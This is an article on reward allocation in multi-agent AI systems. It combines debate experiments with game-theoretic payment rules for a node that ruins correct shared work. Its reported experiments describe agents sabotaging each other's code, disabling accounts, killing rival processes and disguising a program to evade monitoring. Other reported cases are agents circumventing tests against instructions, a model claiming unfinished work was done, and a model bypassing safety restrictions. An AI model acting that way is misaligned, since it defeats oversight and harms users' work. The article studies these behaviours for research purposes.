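# Reward allocation in multi-agent AI systems when a node destroys a correct shared result

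## What does it mean for an AI node to destroy a correct shared result?

Reward allocation in a multi-agent AI system is the division of payment or credit among AI agents that work together on a task. The usual question is how to share the reward for a success, but the question changes when one agent receives correct work from the others and replaces it with wrong work. Under some payment rules, that agent loses nothing or even gets paid. This problem has no settled name. Parts of it appear in cooperative game theory, which divides a group's gains among its members, and in contract theory, which studies how to pay people whose work the employer cannot see. Other parts appear in research on prediction markets and in reinforcement learning, where a reward is a number used to train a model.

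A *node* is one AI agent or service that reads the shared result and may change it. The *shared result* is the answer, program, document or model that the nodes produce together. A *destroying node* is a node whose action makes a correct shared result wrong, by error or on purpose. The *payment rule* is the function that sets each node's reward, in money or as a training signal, based on what happened. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decentralised agent economies, uses "agentic node" more narrowly, for a participant with a persistent identity and control over resources such as models, data or tools. Persistent identity matters when nodes can be fined, because an owner who can abandon a node's name can leave its fines unpaid.

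### Where nodes share a result

The simplest setting is an answer pipeline, in which each node works on the previous node's output. *SYLVA* (Zhao, 2026), a design for a market of AI agents, gives the example of an invoice for medical equipment. One agent converts the currency, another calculates the tariff, a third adds a buffer for inventory risk and the last generates the payment. If the tariff agent invents a figure, the invoice is wrong even if the other three agents do their work correctly.

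In a debate, nodes exchange answers and reasons for a few rounds and then commit to one joint answer. A node destroys a correct answer there by talking the others out of it, not by overwriting a file. Some groups instead use a blackboard, a message board that every member can read and write to. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests both arrangements.

Destruction is easiest to see in shared codebases. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of coding agents that work in one repository for separate developers. Each agent starts with only its own developer's request.

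The shared result can also be a model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a scheme that let anyone on the internet contribute updates to a 1.2-billion-parameter language model and paid contributors in crypto tokens. A validator measures the model's error on sample text before and after applying a node's update. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used the same scheme in *Covenant-72B* for a 72-billion-parameter model, and the paid participants could join and leave freely during the run.

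Gauntlet's contributors have different owners, as do the agents in open markets for AI services. These markets are already large. According to *AgentValve* (2026), x402, a protocol for paying per web request, processed over 160 million payments by agents in the year before June 2026.

### Error, careless overwriting and sabotage

A node can destroy a correct result in good faith. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) identifies 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer both when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only its peers' positions, but gave it up after reading their reasoning. The agent went from a correct answer to a wrong one in 166 cases and from a wrong answer to a correct one in 146. In the rest, it was wrong before and after. The agent did much the same thing each time: it read an argument and accepted it. A penalty on changing one's answer would have suppressed nearly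 as many corrections as mistakes.

In careless overwriting, unlike honest error, the node never properly weighs the work it replaces. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for pairs of coding agents, includes a case where the first agent wrote a correct pattern for recognising a type of identifier and warned its partner not to touch that section. The partner added its own version of the whole section anyway. The merge kept the partner's version, which lacked the required curly braces, and the tests failed. Carlini describes a milder form in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, where 16 agents working on one compiler all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

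Mediratta and colleagues' transcripts suggest how this happens. Agents that could see who had made earlier edits often compared those edits with their own assignment, mistook them for failed attempts at it, and replaced them. When the second agent overwrote the first agent's lines, the first agent's requirement passed its tests in 37% of runs, compared with 73% otherwise. The second agent's pass rate stayed about the same, so an agent rewarded only for its own tests would have lost almost no reward by overwriting.

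Deliberate sabotage also happens, though so far the clear cases come from experiments. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own. Their intent was still mixed, because each agent was carrying out a legitimate instruction.

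A payment rule usually cannot separate these cases, because it is based on outcomes. Economists call this problem moral hazard, or hidden action. The party that pays sees the outcome and has to guess at the effort or intent behind it. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that teams of language models have this problem because of how they are built. A supervising agent does not see everything its sub-agents have read, nobody can read intentions off a model's parameters, and agents often compose explanations for their decisions afterwards. The same problem arises in Lidin and colleagues' Gauntlet, where a bad update may be an attack, a fault, or a failed good-faith attempt to earn more. In all three cases, the validator measures the same result, a worse model.

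One response is to treat repetition as a proxy for intent. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, starts with warnings, then imposes rate limits, suspension and finally a ban. It escalates slowly enough that a brief malfunction is unlikely to trigger harsher penalties. This protects honest nodes that make occasional errors, but it also means only a light penalty for a saboteur who needs to act just once.

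### Training signals and money

In training, a reward is a number that an operator feeds into the procedure that updates a model. The operator can make it negative without losing anything, and the model cannot decline it. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose training teams of language models on credits that fall below zero when an agent lowers the team's score, so that training discourages the harmful behaviour. Their paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

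The absolute size of a penalty can matter very little. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), an agent loses 0.10 for an invalid request for information and 0.05 for every turn in which it speaks. Training compares several candidate responses with their average. Every candidate incurs the same 0.05 penalty, so it cancels out and has no effect on what the model learns. The 0.10 penalty does have an effect because only some candidates incur it.

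Training can still do harm even when the penalty itself has no drawbacks. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that rewarding agents for their apparent share of the work encourages them to claim credit deceptively and hide what they did.

A rule that assigns blame well during training can be impossible to use in a market of independently owned nodes, where a negative payment is a fine that the owner must be willing or forced to pay. Sun and colleagues list individual rationality among the requirements of an agent market, meaning that a node's expected gain, after costs and possible penalties, must be at least as good as what it could get elsewhere. A rule with heavy fines may fail this test for honest nodes that sometimes make mistakes, and those nodes will stay out of the market. Dishonest nodes can also escape fines. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous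 AI* (2026) points out that operators can copy or replace agents and run them under changing identities, which makes sanctions hard to enforce.

### A running example

Suppose a correct result is worth 90 to the customer and a wrong one is worth 0. Node A produces the correct result, node B reads it and passes it on unchanged, and node C replaces it with a wrong one. In the *unrepaired case*, the work ends there and the customer receives the wrong result. In the *repaired case*, a fourth node, D, restores a saved copy of A's result, and the customer receives the correct result. Restoring a saved copy is common in software, where version control keeps old copies. Some of the agents that Mediratta and colleagues studied restored their own overwritten edits this way.

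Comparing payment rules requires knowing what each node changed, and so what would have happened without it. The *coalition value* v(S) is what the result would be worth if only the nodes in the set S had taken part. This definition needs a convention for the missing nodes. Yang and colleagues replay the recorded run and replace each absent agent with a fixed baseline, such as one that does nothing. With a do-nothing baseline, the result passes unchanged through the step of B, C or D if that node is removed, but removing A leaves no correct result to pass on, spoil or restore.

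In the unrepaired case, v(S) is 90 if S contains A but not C, and 0 otherwise. In the repaired case, v(S) is 90 if S contains A and either lacks C or contains D, and 0 otherwise.

| Nodes taking part (with or without B) | Unrepaired case | Repaired case |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0 | 0 |
| A present, C absent | 90 | 90 |
| A and C present, D absent | 0 | 0 |
| A, C and D present | does not arise | 90 |

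B makes no difference to any of these values, even though a node that handles correct work without damaging it has arguably done what everyone wanted.

The example assumes that one wrong replacement destroys all the value, but under some ways of scoring joint work, errors do much less damage. He and colleagues consider groups that submit the combined list of all their members' claims. If the score counts only how many of the true findings appear on the list, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim has any chance of being true. False claims then never lower the group's score, so no payment rule based on that score can penalize anyone for them.

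### Terms for comparing payment rules

A node's *marginal contribution* is the change in value when it joins a given set S of other nodes: v(S with the node) minus v(S without it). When C joins A and B, the value drops from 90 to 0, so C's marginal contribution is −90. When C joins B alone, its contribution is 0 because B alone has no value to destroy. D contributes 90 when it joins A, B and C, but nothing when it joins only A and B. The same node can therefore look harmful, useless or valuable depending on which nodes it joins.

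A rule is *incentive compatible* if the desired action is also each node's best choice. Rauba and colleagues illustrate the idea with a gold miner whose employer sees only how much gold the miner finds. Hard work costs the miner 10 and raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. Under a flat wage, the miner has no reason to work hard. A bonus for a good find gives the miner a reason if an extra one-third chance of receiving it is worth at least 10. For a miner who values money at face value, the bonus must be at least 30. (The paper gives 100 for a miner who values each extra dollar less than the last, but its own utility function implies 900.) The corresponding condition for node C is that it earns more reward by passing on A's correct result than by replacing it with a wrong one.

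*Budget balance* means that the payments to the nodes add up to exactly what the result is worth. The nodes have 90 to divide if the result is repaired and nothing if it isn't, in which case A can receive money for its good work only if another node pays in the same amount. Yang and colleagues encounter this problem when a team fails. Credits that must sum to zero obscure responsibility and can penalise an agent that was trying to repair the damage, so they look for the first harmful message instead of dividing the score. Markets often use a weaker condition, which Sun and colleagues define as expected incoming transfers that at least cover the outgoing ones.

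*Limited liability* is the limit on what the system can take from a node, usually the deposit its owner paid in advance plus any unpaid earnings. If C has deposited 10 and has no unpaid earnings, a fine of 90 collects only 10. The customer or the other nodes bear the remaining 80.

### Three ways a payment rule can fail

A rule can *charge nobody*, so that no node's reward falls because of the damage and the customer bears the whole loss. Zhao describes how this happens with x402 and similar systems that collect payment before delivery. Each step's fee is final before anyone has checked the finished work, so no payment is left to withhold when the error is found.

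A rule can penalize every agent equally. In Zhao's pipeline, all four agents lose the same amount when the customer rejects the invoice, although only one made the mistake. Zhao calls this "blame collapse" and argues that it drives accurate specialists out of the market. A single team reward causes a related problem in training because every agent receives the same reward, and, as He and colleagues note, each agent's contribution can't be seen from it.

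A rule can also *pay the destroying node*. Sun and colleagues describe an escrow, an account that holds the customer's money until an evaluator approves the work. It operates as designed but still pays for work that does not meet the task, because the approval was poor evidence of quality. If the evaluator approves C's wrong version, C collects the payment. In the repaired case, a rule based only on the final result may give C a share of the 90 that the correct answer is worth. A rule can also pay C while charging nobody for the loss. For example, a flat fee for each step pays C for the step that caused the loss and deducts nothing for it.

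## How often do AI agents spoil correct shared work?

In experiments, groups of AI agents have turned about 1% to 24% of their correct answers into wrong ones. The rate depends on the models, the task and the way the agents exchange answers. Nearly all the figures come from staged tests, and in most of those tests no agent was trying to do harm.

### Debates that lose a correct answer

Debates give the clearest counts, because researchers know the right answer and can record each agent's answer before and after the discussion. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into ten groups of three. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, debating for two rounds before voting, and the researchers repeated this with five random seeds. Compared with a vote before any discussion, debate lowered accuracy in all ten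 groups on common-sense questions, in seven on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and in four on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The worst fall was from 40% to 28%, for one Llama and two Mistral agents on MMLU. The largest gain was 5.6 percentage points, for a group with one agent of each model. Among agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

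Those models are weak by current standards. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) reports a test of three copies of a newer model, GLM-4.6, on 200 multiple-choice questions. Before the debate, the majority was right on 152 of them. Debate spoiled 6 of those answers and corrected 5 of the other 48. Because the corrections nearly offset the losses, accuracy only fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. Llama panels lost their correct majorities more often, in 8.46% of cases.

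If a group answers a share p of questions correctly before it debates, then loses a share L of those correct answers and repairs a share R of the wrong ones, its accuracy changes by (1 − p)R − pL. Debate therefore helps only if R/L is greater than p/(1 − p). The GLM panel started at 76%, so it had to repair wrong answers at more than 3.2 times the rate at which it lost correct ones, but it repaired them at only 2.6 times that rate. A group that starts at 90% needs a ratio above 9, so careless revision does more harm when the original work is good.

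Debate between agents can be changed to spoil far fewer correct answers without repairing fewer wrong ones. *HCP-MAD* (2026) compares standard debate with a new protocol on MMLU. Standard debate spoiled 18.2% of the responses that started out right and repaired 33.3% of those that started out wrong (14.85% and 6.11% of all responses, respectively). The new protocol repaired almost the same share, 33.7%, but spoiled only 1.4%. The improvement came from the design of the debate and involved no rewards for the agents.

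A correct answer is much safer when most of the group already holds it. In the logic problems of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time, whichever model they ran on. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 76% of groups whose initial majority was wrong agreed unanimously on that wrong answer after debate, both for Qwen and for Llama. When the same agents reconsidered without communicating, the figures were 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama. Wynn and colleagues found that an agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when nobody else agreed with it. When two nodes argue for a wrong answer and the third gives in, there may be no single node to penalize for destroying the correct answer.

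Revision is also much riskier on some tasks than on others. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares a single model's verdicts with a debating panel's on whether evidence supports a piece of text. On the RAGTruth dataset, the panel was correct in 54.3% of the 3,792 cases where the two disagreed. On WiCE, it was correct in only 29.6% of 2,732 such disagreements. Several of the effects changed direction when the researchers used a different single model, so a loss rate measured on one system can't be assumed to hold for another.

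Deliberately misleading evidence pushes the rate up. For *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), researchers looked for a true sentence that would make GPT-5.6-Luna give a wrong answer to a medical or cybersecurity question it had got right. Luna then debated the question for one round with two other models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Phi-4. Of 232 teams whose vote was still correct before the debate, 55 ended up wrong, while 11 of 232 teams that were already wrong recovered. The researchers kept only questions on which the sentence had fooled Luna, and picked equal numbers of right and wrong teams, so these rates describe successful attacks, not typical work.

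| Test | Correct answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became correct |
|---|---|---|
| *HCP-MAD*, new protocol, MMLU | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, GLM-4.6 | 3.9% (6 of 152) | 10.4% (5 of 48) |
| *HCP-MAD*, standard debate, MMLU | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, misleading sentence | 23.7% (55 of 232) | 4.7% (11 of 232) |

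### Teams that dilute their best member

A group can also lose a correct answer that only one member had. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) let teams of four models talk for four rounds and then vote, on 100 problems from each of five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, at least one member could answer 47.5% of the problems. The teams got 28% right, which is 41.1% below that upper bound. The smallest shortfall was 6.3%, on MMLU Pro. These shortfalls are not loss rates like those in the table, because the upper bound also counts answers that a member got right by luck.

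The paper's abstract attributes the 41.1% to teams that knew who their expert was, but the figure comes from teams that did not. When the researchers named the best-placed member for each problem, the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose to 36%, which cuts the shortfall to about 24%. Naming the expert did not narrow the gap on a task where teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck. The teams' error was 55.6% above the expert's when they did not know who the expert was, and 58.6% above it when they did. Members kept proposing compromises between the expert's ranking and their own, and larger teams deviated further from the expert. This kind of damage is awkward for a payment rule because each node moves the correct result slightly and no single node replaces it.

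Anthropic measured a related failure in groups of four agents that had to pool private facts to choose between two options. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups that chose wrongly had failed to assemble a correct answer rather than destroyed one, but the customer gets the wrong choice either way.

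### One deliberately faulty member

Pappu and colleagues also gave one team member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the others. The teams' results hardly suffered. Their tendency to compromise, which weakens an expert's influence, seems to weaken a saboteur's too. But in this test no honest member had the expert's information, so there was little correct work to destroy.

Sabotage did more damage in a small experiment by the blogger computationalphilosopher, in *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*. Six agents running gpt-5.1-codex-mini carried out a study of random networks. One of them had secret instructions that presented five distortions of the data as scientific standards. (It had refused direct orders to commit fraud.) There were six runs with the saboteur and five without, and the outcome depended on the saboteur's job:

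- As the producer of raw data, it got caught. In one run the auditor read its code and objected, the coordinator demanded a correction six times, and the team finally submitted an incomplete study instead of a false one.
- As the analyst, it built the distortions into the analysis and documented them. The auditor checked that the altered values were consistent with one another and signed off.
- As the auditor, it rewrote the other agents' code at least six times. They reverted its changes, but the corrupted data was what remained at the end.

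Six runs of one model on one task are too few to estimate how often agents spoil correct shared work. But they suggest that a reward rule that exempts checkers from penalties would exempt the node best able to do harm.

A faulty node can also spread its fault to other nodes. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026) reports a study by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School with 17 experiments, six models and 20,111 submissions. Coding agents faced a defective automated test and had instructions not to circumvent it. In one experiment, 94% of agents broke this rule after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those who had seen only legitimate work. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% after the researchers planted one violation. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the defective test in all 84 of its trials with an accepted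 shortcut. The study measured rule-breaking, not how often agents spoiled correct results, but if bad work spreads in the same way, a fine based only on the first node's own step will be much smaller than the loss it caused.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

The most destructive behaviour in these studies occurred in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment. Three agents had access to the same machine and received incompatible orders to rewrite a Python program on it, with Rust, Go and TypeScript as the target languages. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, with each run lasting up to four hours.

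The agents reverted each other's work, then disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring would not target it.

How the conflict ended varied greatly by model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on a resolution. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached some kind of settlement within two hours. More capable models were not reliably more restrained, since Mythos agents often locked out their rivals before making peace.

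A truce did not always save everyone's work. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a speed contest between the three versions, and the losers abandoned the job their own users had given them.

Conflicting instructions caused this damage. The experiment involved no payments, and each agent could obey its user only by undoing what the others had done. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the researchers also gave the agents full administrative control of the machines, and that a coordinator with real authority could have prevented the conflict by choosing one language at the start. A fine on the winner would not have settled which user should get their way. The experiment did not measure how often such conflicts arise. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but gives no details.

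Milder conflicts also reduce performance. *CooperBench* had two agents build features that could conflict, across more than 600 coding tasks, and their success rate was on average 30% lower when they worked together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated four everyday situations, such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests. Both results include work that the agents never finished, so they overstate how much correct work the agents destroyed.

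### Evidence from ordinary use

There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 sessions in which its staff used a near-final version of Mythos 5. Fewer than 10% of the sessions had a clear problem. The most common failure was stating a guess as a fact, with 41 cases. In 16 cases the model claimed to have finished or checked work when it hadn't, and in 9 it bypassed a safety restriction.

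The review did not count spoiled shared results, but it did turn up one possible case. In a session that Anthropic described as typical, the model overwrote a commit from another Claude session on the same branch. It is not known whether the lost commit was correct. Carelessness plausibly explains much of this kind of behavior, but not all of it. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and analysis of its internal workings indicates that it is aware of crossing a line.

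### What the rates mean for a payment rule

If most damage is honest error, a penalty can still affect which nodes take part, but it cannot work mainly by deterring sabotage. In the running example, a correct result is worth 90. Suppose a node pays a fine of 90 whenever it spoils one. A node that spoils correct work as often as the GLM panel did will pay about 3.6 in fines on average for each correct result it handles. At the Llama panels' rate, it will pay about 7.6. If nodes earn a fee of 5 per result, the first node makes a small profit, while the second makes a loss and should leave, although both are honest.

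Making an individual node more careful is harder. Wynn and colleagues told their agents to maximise a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agents gave up correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. However, the models only read about the payoff and were not trained on it. A real penalty could work through training, or by leading a node's owner to choose a better model or pay for more checks.

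Such checks exist. Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from placing a group order until they had read their messages, and this rescued more failed orders than retrying did. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes 1,000 agents that together wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked on its own branch, and a grader checked the proofs they submitted to the shared branch. Few tasks can be checked that well, but an owner who is liable for damage has a reason to use whatever checks are available.

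The same owner also has a reason to keep its node away from other nodes' work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, where agents built a game together, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts largely by staying in their own files, even without a penalty. A heavy fine would make that the safest policy, which would prevent repairs as well as mistakes. In the GLM panel, a penalty harsh enough to stop every change of the majority answer would have saved six correct answers but prevented five repairs.

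## Which payment rules let the destroying node off?

Under three simple payment rules, a destroying node never pays a fine and sometimes earns money. A *fixed fee* gives each node the same amount for every call. *Equal division* splits the value of the final result evenly among the nodes. *Improvement pay with a zero floor* gives a node the value it adds, or nothing if it lowers the value. The table applies all three to the running example, with a fee of 5 per call.

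| Rule | If C passes the result on | Unrepaired case | Repaired case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | A 5, B 5, C 5 | A 5, B 5, C 5 | A 5, B 5, C 5, D 5 |
| Equal division | A 30, B 30, C 30 | A 0, B 0, C 0 | A 22.5, B 22.5, C 22.5, D 22.5 |
| Improvement pay, zero floor | A 90, B 0, C 0 | A 90, B 0, C 0 | A 90, B 0, C 0, D 90 |
| Value of the result | 90 | 0 | 90 |

### Fixed fees

With a fixed fee, C earns 5 whether it passes on A's result or ruins it. If the result isn't repaired, the customer pays 15 for nothing.

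A penalty for wrong results doesn't help if it falls on a node that didn't cause the error. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents exchange pieces of information that they need for their own tasks. If a sender passes on a false value and the recipient submits a task containing it, the penalty reduces the recipient's payoff and leaves the sender's unchanged. In a pipeline, the same rule would fine whichever node delivered C's wrong answer to the customer.

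### Equal division

Equal division pays each of n nodes v(N)/n, where N is the set of all participating nodes. In the unrepaired case v(N) is 0, so A, which did the only useful work, gets the same as C. If A used more resources to produce the result than C used to replace it, A ends up worse off than C. In the repaired case C receives 22.5, a quarter of the value of an answer it tried to replace.

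The rule gives C some reason to leave A's work alone, since C would have earned 30 by passing it on. But C bears only a third of the 90 lost, and in a team of 100 a destroying node would bear only 0.90. Repair weakens the incentive further. C's share then falls from 30 to 22.5 only because D has joined the split. If D is a permanent member who always takes a share, C gets 22.5 whether or not it destroys the work.

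In training, the usual counterpart is the shared team reward. *s$^3$* (2026), a method for training swarms of language-model agents, counts the team as successful if at least one agent reaches the correct final answer. A successful team scores between 0.75 and 1, depending on how much text it generated, and a failing team scores 0. An agent could therefore talk all but one of its teammates out of the right answer, and the team would lose points only for the extra text.

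Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, classed 10 of 84 surveyed entries as using a purely shared reward and 15 as using a mixture. Shared rewards allow free-riding, where an agent does almost nothing and gets equal credit. They also make the effect of any single decision harder to detect as runs get longer. In Zhang's example, a critic's message turns a 1,500-step run from failure into success but gets the same credit as routine messages. A message that turned success into failure would be just as hard to find. *Maestro* (2025) adds that a system-wide reward cannot separate the quality of an agent's reasoning from the correctness of the final decision.

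### Improvement pay with a zero floor

Improvement pay lets C off because rewards cannot go below zero, even though it measures each step. A raises the value from 0 to 90 and earns 90. C then lowers it from 90 to 0, which would cost C 90 if rewards could be negative. Instead, C pays nothing and the customer pays 90 for a worthless result.

If the shared result starts out worthless, the total payout under this rule is the final value plus every loss of value along the way. In the repaired case, that is 90 + 90 = 180 for a result worth 90. Each further round of damage and repair adds another 90, so nodes that can arrange such rounds can increase the total payout.

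The floor is only part of the problem, because C would earn 0 whether it destroyed the result or preserved it. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) addresses this in training by averaging the change in an agent's score and its score afterwards, with no floor. In that paper, the score is for the agent's own answer. Applied to the shared result, the formula would give C (0 + 90)/2 = 45 for passing it on and (−90 + 0)/2 = −45 for destroying it. Even with a floor, C would earn 45 less for destroying the result than for passing it on. But the customer would pay for that incentive. In the unrepaired case, the floored version costs 135 because B now earns 45 for leaving the result unchanged.

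Contract theorists often deliberately rule out negative payments. *Anonymous Contracts* (2026) calls this condition limited liability, and says it is often economically justified and rules out trivial solutions. The condition corresponds to a node with no deposit or unpaid earnings to take.

### The axiom behind equal division

Equal division may look like a refusal to think about who did what, but it also follows from a specific principle about destroying nodes. Cooperative game theory compares payment rules through *axioms*, conditions that a rule must meet for every possible set of coalition values. The standard list for the Shapley value, which averages a node's marginal contributions, has four:

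- *Efficiency*: the payments add up to v(N). This is budget balance under another name.
- *Additivity*: a node's pay for two jobs taken together equals its pay for the first plus its pay for the second.
- *Equal treatment*: two nodes that add the same value to every coalition of the other nodes get the same pay.
- *Null player property*: a node that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.

Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. Node B is a null player in both versions of the running example, because adding it to any coalition S doesn't change the value v(S).

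A player is a *nullifying player* if every coalition that contains it is worth 0. The *nullifying player property* requires that such a player get 0. C is a nullifying player in the unrepaired case but not in the repaired case, because there A, C and D together are worth 90.

*Null or Nullifying Players* (van den Brink, 2007) showed that replacing null players with nullifying players in such characterisations of the Shapley value yields equal division. An earlier working paper, *Null or Zero Players* (van den Brink, 2004), has the same result but calls nullifying players "zero players". In the version given in *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players* (Casajus and Huettner, 2013), equal division is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, additivity, equal treatment and the nullifying player property.

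Paying 0 to a node that ruins everything sounds like a sanction. In fact it is protection, because it forbids a fine.

To prove this, we split the table of coalition values into pieces, each of which keeps the value of one coalition T and sets all the others to 0. The pieces add up to the original table, so by additivity we only need to know what the rule pays for each piece.

1. Suppose T is not the full team. Any node outside T is nullifying in this piece, because a coalition that contains it cannot be T and so is worth 0. Outsiders therefore get 0.
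2. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal pay. The full team is worth 0 in this piece, and by efficiency the payments must add up to 0. The members get 0 too.
3. Suppose T is the full team. Now all n nodes are interchangeable and share v(N), so each gets v(N)/n.

Adding up the pieces gives everyone v(N)/n. In the unrepaired case, the only nonzero pieces are A alone and A with B, each worth 90. These two values are the only evidence against C, but by steps 1 and 2, neither affects anyone's pay.

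In the piece where only A and B together, without C, have any value, C is not a null player, because adding it lowers the value from 90 to 0. The null player property therefore doesn't require C's pay in that piece to be zero, and the pay can be negative. This is how the credits that Yang and colleagues propose can fall below zero.

### What equal division does to the other nodes

Equal division also makes the other nodes' pay independent of their work. *Preserving or removing special players* (Béal, Rémila and Solal, 2013) proves that as long as a nullifying player remains, removing any other player leaves everybody else's pay unchanged. In the unrepaired case, B and C get 0 whether or not A takes part. If A expects C to destroy the result, A has no financial reason to produce one.

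Ferrières (2016), in *Nullified equal loss property and equal division values*, studies what happens when a player becomes null. Under equal division, every other player's payoff changes by the same amount. If C passed all work on instead of destroying it, A and B would each gain 30, even though A made the result and B only forwarded it.

*Equal surplus division*, a close relative of equal division, gives A more. Each node first gets what it could achieve alone, and the nodes then split the remaining gain or loss equally. A alone is worth 90, so the unrepaired case leaves a loss of 90 to split three ways. A ends up with 60, and C pays 30, but so does B. In the repaired case, A gets all 90, and C and D get nothing, even though D made the repair.

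### The 2026 extension

*Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) examines the effect of weakening the axioms about special players. It assumes at least three players and strengthens additivity to linearity, which also requires that doubling every value doubles every payment.

*Null player neutrality* concerns a node that takes on a second job in which it is a null player. The second job may change the node's pay, but only through what the full team earns from it. The values of the smaller coalitions in that job must not matter. With efficiency, linearity and equal treatment, this condition allows exactly the rules of the form

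α × equal division + (1 − α) × Shapley value,

where α can be any real number. The null player property is what forces α to be 0.

These mixtures fine the destroying node less as α rises. Equal division pays C nothing in the unrepaired case, so a mixture charges C 1 − α times its fine under the Shapley value, which is half the fine at α = ½ and nothing at α = 1. A negative α makes the fine larger than under the Shapley value, but innocent nodes then pay as well. At α = −1, B would owe 22.5 in the repaired case even though it passed on a correct result.

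*Nullifying player neutrality* is the same condition for a second job in which the node is nullifying. With efficiency and equal treatment, it leaves no such range and permits only equal division, even without linearity. The difference comes from the second job's total value. If a null player is present, that total can be any number, so pay may vary with it. If a nullifying player is present, the total is always 0, the same as for a job in which every coalition is worth nothing. Neutrality then requires the node's pay to be the same whichever of these two jobs is added. Adding the worthless job changes nothing, so adding the other can't change the node's pay either.

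Van den Brink had already used that conclusion as an axiom, called *coalitional standard equivalence*. Suppose C does one job properly and, on a second job, ruins whatever the others produce. Its combined pay must equal its pay for the first job alone, so an operator cannot deduct the damage from what C earned on the first job. An operator who wants to make such deductions has to give up equal division.

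### The case for the simple rules

Fixed fees and equal shares are easy to run because they need no record of who changed what and no estimate of how the work would have gone without a particular node. With a fixed fee, the owner and the customer also know the price in advance. *s$^3$* gives another reason to reward the team as a whole. If the reward were an average of individual scores, each agent would gain from its own correct answer, so the agents would tend to work alone and then debate until they agreed.

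Equal pay can also hold a group together. *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* (2026) cites Suma Wholefoods, a British wholesaler that pays everyone the same because it regards every worker as a co-owner and every contribution as essential. The paper adds that equal pay isn't viable everywhere. It seems to suit nodes with one owner better than an open market, where a stranger can join and collect a share.

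*Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) compares the buyer's best profit when payments can differ with its best profit when every hired agent gets the same payment. For a broad class of tasks, the worst-case ratio grows slowly, in proportion to log n / log log n for n agents. For a still broader class, it can grow at least as fast as the square root of n. When the agents' contributions add up, the best equal-pay contract is easy to compute, while finding the best unrestricted one is NP-hard. That advantage disappears for more complicated tasks. The model is about agents that may choose not to help, so the slow growth gives little reassurance to a buyer whose agents may destroy each other's work.

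A separate line of theory supports simple sharing when the buyer knows little about what the agents can do. The review *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) summarises a result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. If the buyer knows of at least one profitable action and judges contracts by their worst case, one of the best contracts pays the agent a fixed share of output. For teams, similar reasoning leads to payments proportional to the joint result.

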